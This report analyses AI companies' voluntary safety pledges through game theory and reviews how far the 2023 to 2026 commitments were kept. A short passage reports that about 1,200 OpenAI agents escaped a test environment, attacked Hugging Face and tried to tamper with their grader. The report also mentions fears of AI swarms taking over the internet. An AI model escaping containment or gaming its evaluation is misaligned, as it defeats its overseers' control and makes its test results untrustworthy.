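In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who unconditionally commits to cooperate guarantees the other player 120 for defecting. If she instead commits to cooperate only if he makes the same commitment, he gets 90 by making it and at most 70 by refusing. She gets 90 if he accepts and 70 if he refuses and both defect, so she avoids the payoff of 10 for cooperating alone. It is therefore an equilibrium for both players to make the conditional commitment.

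The condition must refer to the other player's commitment. If each player only said "I will cooperate if you cooperate", they would keep their word whether both cooperated or both defected. Each player must also be able to see the other's commitment before acting and know that it is binding. Zhu and colleagues note that existing schemes require players to reveal their commitment strategies, or the source code of the programs that play for them, which may be impractical.

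In a simpler proposed procedure, each player announces an action, sees what the others have announced, and then accepts or rejects the joint plan. The players must carry out the plan only if everyone accepts it. This requires less disclosure, but something must still force the players to act once they have agreed.

A company can't bind itself like this just by announcing that it will delay a system if its rivals do. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, each still gains by releasing its system while the others wait. In a stag hunt, a conditional pledge is more useful because a company can make it without promising to wait alone. But the company must still be able to tell, early enough to respond, whether its rivals are waiting.

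### Which game AI companies are playing

Researchers disagree about whether AI development gives companies and countries a reason to keep such pledges. In a 2016 model of an AI race, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how each team's wish to finish first could lead it to neglect safety. More teams could increase the danger, and so could better information about one another's capabilities. Openness about each company's progress may therefore make a race more dangerous, even though checking a pledge requires some openness.

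*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the prisoner's dilemma also underlies a common argument for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the leading AI companies and concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down wouldn't hold. In its model, better safety research doesn't fully solve the problem, because companies race faster when the risk falls, which cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain.

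*Against racing to AGI* disputes that racing serves the racer's own interest, arguing that it makes various risks worse, that its benefits may be smaller than people expect, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) compares a race between states to a stag hunt, where the race is to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If the race is dangerous enough, each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium.

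*The Manhattan Trap* also doubts that commitments could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake, because no realistic penalty would be large enough. If that is right, pledges about superintelligence can work between states only when the game is already a stag hunt.

Others have looked for conditions that make cooperation easier. In 2019, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield described responsible AI development as a collective action problem that companies could make easier to solve, for instance by building trust. Travis LaCroix and Aydin Mohseni later used an evolutionary model to argue for seeking cooperation in small groups, where cooperating requires little sacrifice and people think the risk of failure is high.

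Companies may also face different games in different decisions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI systems behave in such conflicts, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Two companies might therefore keep a pledge to use the same safety test but break a pledge to delay their next model.

Whether two players do better by both being safe can also depend on whether we consider one round or the whole race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a version of Han's game in which each player gets 1 per round if both are safe and 2 if both are unsafe, so in a single round they have no reason to want safety. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which uses the same two-player race to study AI systems, gives its expected length as nine rounds. Over a whole race,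 two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both therefore do better being safe if the risk of disaster is above about 13 per cent.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely a racer is to suffer a disaster and how much speed it gains by ignoring safety. In the main example from Han and colleagues, someone who puts the risk at 60 per cent and someone who puts it at 70 per cent would disagree about which game it is, even if they agreed on everything else.

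Two companies can disagree in the same way, for example if one puts the risk at 50 per cent and the other at 70 per cent. The first expects a payoff of 76.2 if it works unsafely against a safe rival and 51 if both work safely, so it would break a pledge even if it were sure the other would keep its own. The second would rather both worked safely, but if it knows what the first believes, it should expect an unsafe rival and work unsafely too. Evidence that convinced the first company of the danger would help this pair more than another exchange of pledges.

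## AI companies' safety commitments since 2023 and how far they were kept

AI companies made their first major safety pledges to a government on 21 July 2023. The White House announced that day that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments (WilmerHale, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, 2023). Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed up that September (White House, 2023), and Apple joined in July 2024. The agreement set no penalty for breaking a commitment.

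### Eight promises to the White House

The table lists the promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), with an estimate of how much of each an outsider could check. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model.

| Promise | What an outsider could check |
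|---|---|
| Red-team new models, with help from independent experts | Only what the company reports |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | Whether the company joined a forum, but not what it shares there |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | Very little, unless the weights leak |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Nearly everything, since a reward scheme has to be public to work |
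| Mark AI-generated sound and images | Most of it, by testing the product |
| Publish reports on what models can and can't do | Whether the reports exist, and partly whether they are accurate |
| Give priority to research on risks to society | The published research, but not its priority within the company |
| Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges | Little of use, since almost any project would count |

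The July promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they required little of a company that trailed the leaders. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues. DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) concluded that the promises would provide "some measure of accountability" until then.

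Hardly any of the eight White House commitments requires a company to trust its rivals. A company can publish a report or pay people to find flaws whatever its competitors do, and it may gain from doing so alone. None of the commitments requires a company to hold back a model that fails its tests. They are therefore better evidence of whether companies keep their promises than of whether pledges help them coordinate.

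### The promise made at Seoul

The next set of promises did include restraint. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, during a summit it co-hosted with South Korea. Sixteen companies signed, including Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, Mistral from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure their models' risks. According to Total Telecom, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't mitigate its risks.

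A company that keeps this last promise while its rivals ignore it is like the hunter in a stag hunt who waits for the stag alone. This promise is also the hardest to check, because each company writes its own framework and outsiders seldom hear about a model that a company decided not to build.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, when twenty had signed the commitment to publish one. Some governments have since begun to require such frameworks, so a newer count would no longer measure voluntary compliance.

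At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which preceded the Seoul summit, four leading developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access.

### Scoring the White House commitments

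In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions about what companies had done. These include whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from its own staff and whether it reports the limitations of its models.

With 16 companies, this gave 480 answers. The team used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent. The whole team then discussed the rest until they agreed.

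The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77 per cent) and Microsoft (73 per cent). Apple came last with 4 points (13 per cent), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better.

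Signing early doesn't seem to have been enough to earn a high score, since Inflection signed in July and scored only 37 per cent. The other six early signatories took the top six places, and they were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. It is unclear from the scores whether these companies did well because they belonged to the forum, because they were large, or because they had cared more about safety from the start.

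Some promises also fared much better than others, as a selection of the 30 questions shows.

| What the company promised | Companies with enough public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report what its models shouldn't be used for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Red-team for every kind of risk listed | 2 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
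| Give its trust and safety team real resources or authority | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score, 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on it. Rewards for reporting flaws averaged 34 per cent, although companies have good reason to advertise such schemes. Marking AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92 per cent, but half of the companies got most of their points on it because they made no models that produce either. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent.

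### Why a zero need not mean a broken promise

The researchers gave a company a zero whenever they found too little public evidence, whether it had broken the promise or kept it without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. A company might guard its model weights well but not describe how, since the details could help a thief. The average score of 53 per cent therefore measures how much companies had shown publicly, and they may have kept more of their promises than that.

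However, for each question about protecting weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so those that scored zero could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

The scores are also too generous because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also acted against the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Much of the initial disagreement between the two scorers came from vague wording in the commitments, which the companies also had to interpret.

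If a company keeps a pledge in secret, its rivals have little more reason to rely on it than if the company had broken it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

A company that promises safeguards whatever its rivals do may end up being the only one that has them. OpenAI addressed this problem in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for AI systems that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

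OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It could then lower its safeguards only if doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to admit the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

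OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. The sentence still drew one of the main objections to the new policy, according to Fortune (2025), which sought a response from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

To illustrate the concern with invented numbers, suppose a rival's unguarded system creates a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe. A company with strict safeguards adds an independent chance of 0.1 per cent, and one with looser safeguards adds 1 per cent. If one company loosens its safeguards, the total risk rises from about 10.1 to 10.9 per cent, an increase the company might not consider meaningful. If nine companies reason the same way and loosen theirs, the total rises from about 10.8 to 17.8 per cent.

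If every careful company adopted the requirement to stay more protective than the rival, none could become as lax as the most careless developer, but all could come close. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the conditions held.

The clause might discourage a rival from cutting corners, because a company gains most from carelessness when everyone else stays careful. But OpenAI says only that it "may" respond, and a rival that is already ahead may not mind if it does. In the race model of Han and colleagues, developers who copied a careless rival usually did so too late.

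OpenAI also committed to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. In August 2026 it warned that its Astra model might reach this level in cybersecurity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused many Astra-related projects until they could meet a stricter security standard. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards.

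It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept its rule. It stopped some work, to its own disadvantage, but the rule calls for halting development until the safeguards are specified, and OpenAI decides when they are. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, two weeks before the announcement about Astra, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

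### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise didn't depend on what anyone else did. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety work falls behind.

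On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped this promise, citing a collective action problem. It wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

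Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A single company might also be unable to build some of the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

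Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before having to choose between keeping it and falling behind. That choice would have been the real test, because an unconditional promise is useful to rivals only as an assurance that one company will wait whatever the others do. But a company that no longer expects to keep a promise does less harm by saying so than by letting others rely on it.

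In place of the old promise, Anthropic made three that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic would need | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |
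| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it reduces risk significantly and would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to wait in a close race with a careless competitor. In terms of the earlier stag hunt, it has promised to cooperate when it can see that the other players are cooperating, and when it has nothing worthwhile to gain by defecting.

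The promise about careful competitors requires a lot of evidence because Anthropic would have to be sure of every competitor, as in the larger stag hunts. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Because the promise depends on what competitors do and not on what they have promised, it has the same weakness as "I will cooperate if you cooperate". Every company could make this promise, carry on without strong safeguards and still keep its word.

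How long a promise will last also matters. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust that helps to oversee the company, and Anthropic need only publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, though it still included the appendix on competitors. A rival that delays a model for several months in reliance on the appendix could learn at any point during the delay that the terms had changed.

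### Reputation, employees and the law

A company that breaks a pledge can lose goodwill, but only if people notice. Of 16 companies, 11 publish too little about how they protect their model weights, which makes a breach hard for people to notice. People may also disagree about what counts as a breach. Meta says it has kept its promise to share information because it publishes details of its models' capabilities and limits. Wang and colleagues gave Meta no credit for this because they took the promise to mean sharing information that isn't already public.

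A company therefore risks more damage to its reputation by abandoning a clear promise than a vague one, which gives it a reason to make vague promises. Anthropic's promise to pause was clear enough that removing it made the news.

Employees can see much that outsiders can't. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected breach of its safety framework and ask for a summary of test results, with limits for sensitive information. Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and says it won't use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. It also plans to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it has followed its procedures. These arrangements make it more likely that somebody will detect a breach, although each company wrote the rules for handling complaints against it.

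Job candidates can also put pressure on companies that have made no commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

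Amodei stands to benefit from this account. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other companies about why they lost those candidates. He also objects that Anthropic sets its example by racing to build powerful AI, which encourages others to race too.

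In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about safety, and investors can sue over misleading safety statements that affected the price of their shares. These rules work better against false claims about the present than against broken promises. A company is lying if it says it has a security programme when it has none, but one that meant to delay a model and then changed its mind may have deceived nobody, especially if it had said that its plans might change. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, as "not hard commitments".

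Some governments have turned parts of these pledges into law. Anthropic says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. California also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and can fine them up to $1 million for a violation.

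A fine of this size could hardly turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt for companies with billions of dollars in revenue. The investigation and publicity that come with it might do them more harm. The companies also still write the frameworks, so a law that punishes them for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic deals with such laws in separate compliance documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy can contain promises that the law doesn't enforce.

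### Keeping a promise without changing course

All 16 companies kept the promise to report what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the market, since a company that wants to sell a model has to tell customers what it does. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published safety frameworks in 2023 when they promised at Seoul to publish them. A company can keep promises like these without changing its behaviour.

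Conversely, a company that spent heavily on protecting its model weights because of its pledge, but told nobody, would have scored zero. Measuring a pledge's effect requires knowing what the company would have done without it, which the compliance study wasn't designed to find out.

Anthropic says its safety policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers, because it had to meet a standard it had set for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. It activated the safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported that the company had built an automated system for finding ways around these classifiers, nearly three months before its target date. Anthropic graded its own work in both cases and might have done it without these commitments, but a specific standard or date lets others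 see whether the work got done.

There is better evidence that published frameworks influence other companies. Anthropic claims its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months. OpenAI's framework partly supports this. In it, OpenAI says that two kinds of safety report it adopted parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that a framework from Meta helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

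Safety frameworks have spread among AI companies much more easily than promises to wait. This is a kind of coordination, but it resembles two firms agreeing on a format for accident reports. Each company gains something from using methods that others recognise, and none has to fall behind to do so.

Companies may also delay releases without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

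## The pledges of 2026 to slow frontier AI development

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November followed months of public talk about slowing down, which began after an accident at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 of the company's AI agents escaped from a closed test environment. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them.

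The table lists the main pledges and the steps that followed. An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside a company with access much like an employee's. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model.

| Date | Pledge or step | Did it depend on rivals? | What it cost | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees of several AI companies call for slower development | It asked for government action | Almost nothing | There was nothing to check |
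| 12 September | Anthropic promises to admit embedded evaluators | No | Some secrecy | The evaluators |
| 12 September | OpenAI promises the same | No, though it came in reply | Some secrecy | The evaluators, within agreed limits |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord on audits | They signed together | Staff time and auditors' fees | An auditor that each company chooses |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a six-week delay in pretraining | No | Part of its lead | Anthropic, and perhaps its evaluators |
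| 30 November | Anthropic announces a 14-day wait before a new model helps build others | No | Two weeks of faster research per model | Anthropic, and perhaps its evaluators |
| 30 November | OpenAI calls for limits on superintelligence | Yes, rivals would share the limits | Some commercially sensitive data | Nobody yet |

### A letter, an essay and three replies

The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came from senior employees of several leading companies. They wanted governments to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They also acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

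The signatories couldn't commit their employers to anything. But the letter gave each company evidence that people inside its rivals would also welcome a way to slow down together. This was evidence about the rivals' payoffs, not about what they planned to do. A company that had assumed it was in a prisoner's dilemma now had some reason to think it might be in a stag hunt, if those employees had a say in what their companies did.

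On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI models to improve more slowly, but not for a halt. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm like OpenAI's might be able to take over the internet. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Of these steps, Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Amodei called some forms of coordination between companies "legally challenging".

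Three rivals replied that day, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed 90 minutes later that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

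Only Altman's reply came with a promise. He said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In an interview released the same day, he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's main worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

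Berkowitz wrote that it was not yet clear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant. No company could break a promise to slow down that had no date or measure, so rivals had little to rely on.

### An accord about audits

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but on 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all this.

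The accord contains no promise to slow down. Under its terms, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

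The accord, like the White House commitments of 2023, requires little trust between competitors, because a company can hire an auditor whatever its rivals do. But it does not guarantee that audits at different companies will be comparable. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

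The companies met White House officials on 3 December and agreed, Reuters reports, that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then. These dates make a breach easier to see, because from January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is, and a company without one will have missed a deadline it accepted in public.

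### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei considered embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that the evaluators can check whether a company follows its stated practices.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, the testing organisation that had counted companies' safety frameworks, had office space, company computers and access to internal systems. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. Of these, Apollo Research has published the most detail about its terms. The table compares Apollo's terms at OpenAI with METR's at Anthropic, based on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*,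 UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| What they may examine | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Agreed claims about particular models and periods |
| What is off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
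| What they may publish | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, which Anthropic can't veto | Two reports with their own conclusions |
| What the company may remove | Narrowly defined details, and METR may publicly question the cuts | Confidential details, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

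Several researchers think OpenAI's programme falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz also thinks the programme breaks Altman's pledge, but he welcomes it as a voluntary start.

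Anthropic's arrangement also took some bargaining. Reuters reported that both companies had first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. SecureBio, which reviews the risk of biological and chemical weapons for Anthropic, lacks METR's freedom and needs approval before it publishes. Each company also chooses its own evaluators, which gives the evaluators a reason not to offend it.

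METR has nevertheless published information that rivals would want. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. Outsiders could hardly have measured this, and the finding was unwelcome both for Anthropic, which was calling for restraint, and for anyone hoping that the company had already slowed down.

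Evaluators can report a broken pledge, but they can't stop a company from breaking it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that they "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty for companies to fix the faults evaluators find. Rubio-Licht (2026), who quotes her in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, adds that a company that fails a test should have to repair its model or withhold it. Reports might still be enough for coordination, because in a stag hunt a company mainly needs to know whether its rivals are waiting.

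### Six weeks and fourteen days

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same, according to an article in Lawfare. This pledge has the same weakness as "I will cooperate if you cooperate", and it is also worded as a forecast. In June, Tech Trenches described it as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will", according to its later piece *Same Song, New Ticker*.

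The delay announced on 30 November had no such condition. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later than planned, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how closely its behaviour follows human intentions and values). Amodei wrote in his second essay that Anthropic had taken such steps to show that it believed in the principles he wanted Congress to adopt. He said no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was still unsatisfactory in January.

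Amodei considered a six-week pause substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, it is giving up half its lead. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. But smaller research projects continued, which will make up some of the lost time. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, so it kept earning money from new products.

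METR estimates that if Anthropic had stopped all progress for six weeks out of 52 and worked twice as fast as a year earlier for the rest, it would still have advanced about 1.8 times as far as in the previous year.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but this may not show that investors approved of the delay or saw no cost in it. The blog Tech Trenches points out that a large stock index was adding the company at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy. According to the same blog, Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a recent decision to delay pretraining by more than a month, so the delay was not entirely new to investors.

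The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. But it accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That partly answers the objection, and METR's staff might also be able to check the dates. The harder problem is that Anthropic decides for itself when it has done enough, so a rival can't plan around the delay, which may or may not end in January.

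Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

A fixed wait causes a proportionally larger delay as development speeds up. If each new model took six months to build, a 14-day wait would add about 8 per cent to that time. If AI shortened the work to two weeks, the same wait would halve the pace. If each new model helped to build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, however fast the work became, and the wait that Amodei wants the law to require would allow only about four to six. Older models could keep working during the wait, so it would limit the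 number of generations rather than research as a whole.

This rule will be harder to check than the delay. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and which as capabilities research, and some work serves both purposes. Evaluators who can see internal systems might notice a clear violation, but an outsider could hardly judge a borderline case.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

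Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that OpenAI would abandon superintelligence if building it meant people lost control of what happens to them, and asked every leading developer to make the same commitment, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Nobody can test this promise yet, and a company that wanted to go ahead could claim that people would stay in control.

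Their proposal for common limits is more concrete. Companies would agree on a series of thresholds, and each company would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing the next. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had proposed on 22 November that developers commit to common limits until they reached a "concrete milestone" in understanding and monitoring AI. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* notes that he didn't specify the milestone or who would verify it.

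OpenAI had practical reasons to want this. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", and said it was making such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. OpenAI wants common standards partly so that careful developers don't lose ground, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

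OpenAI published its own perplexity figures, although competitors might learn from them. Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that outsiders can't verify the figures, which come from OpenAI's internal code. Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

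Crossing a limit that companies had set for themselves would bring no automatic loss, whereas missing the known threshold in the climate game does. It would show who had broken the agreement, but something else would have to deter companies from breaking it.

### Why the companies can't simply agree in private

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. The clearest example is rival manufacturers agreeing to produce less so that prices rise. Holland & Knight warns that a court could likewise see a joint AI slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Because the law applies to agreements, a company may still decide independently to delay its models.

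Making statements in public doesn't remove the antitrust risk. After the September statements, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that Amodei's essay and the three replies were part of an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs call the alleged agreement a "shortcut" that replaces individual accountability with collective restraint.

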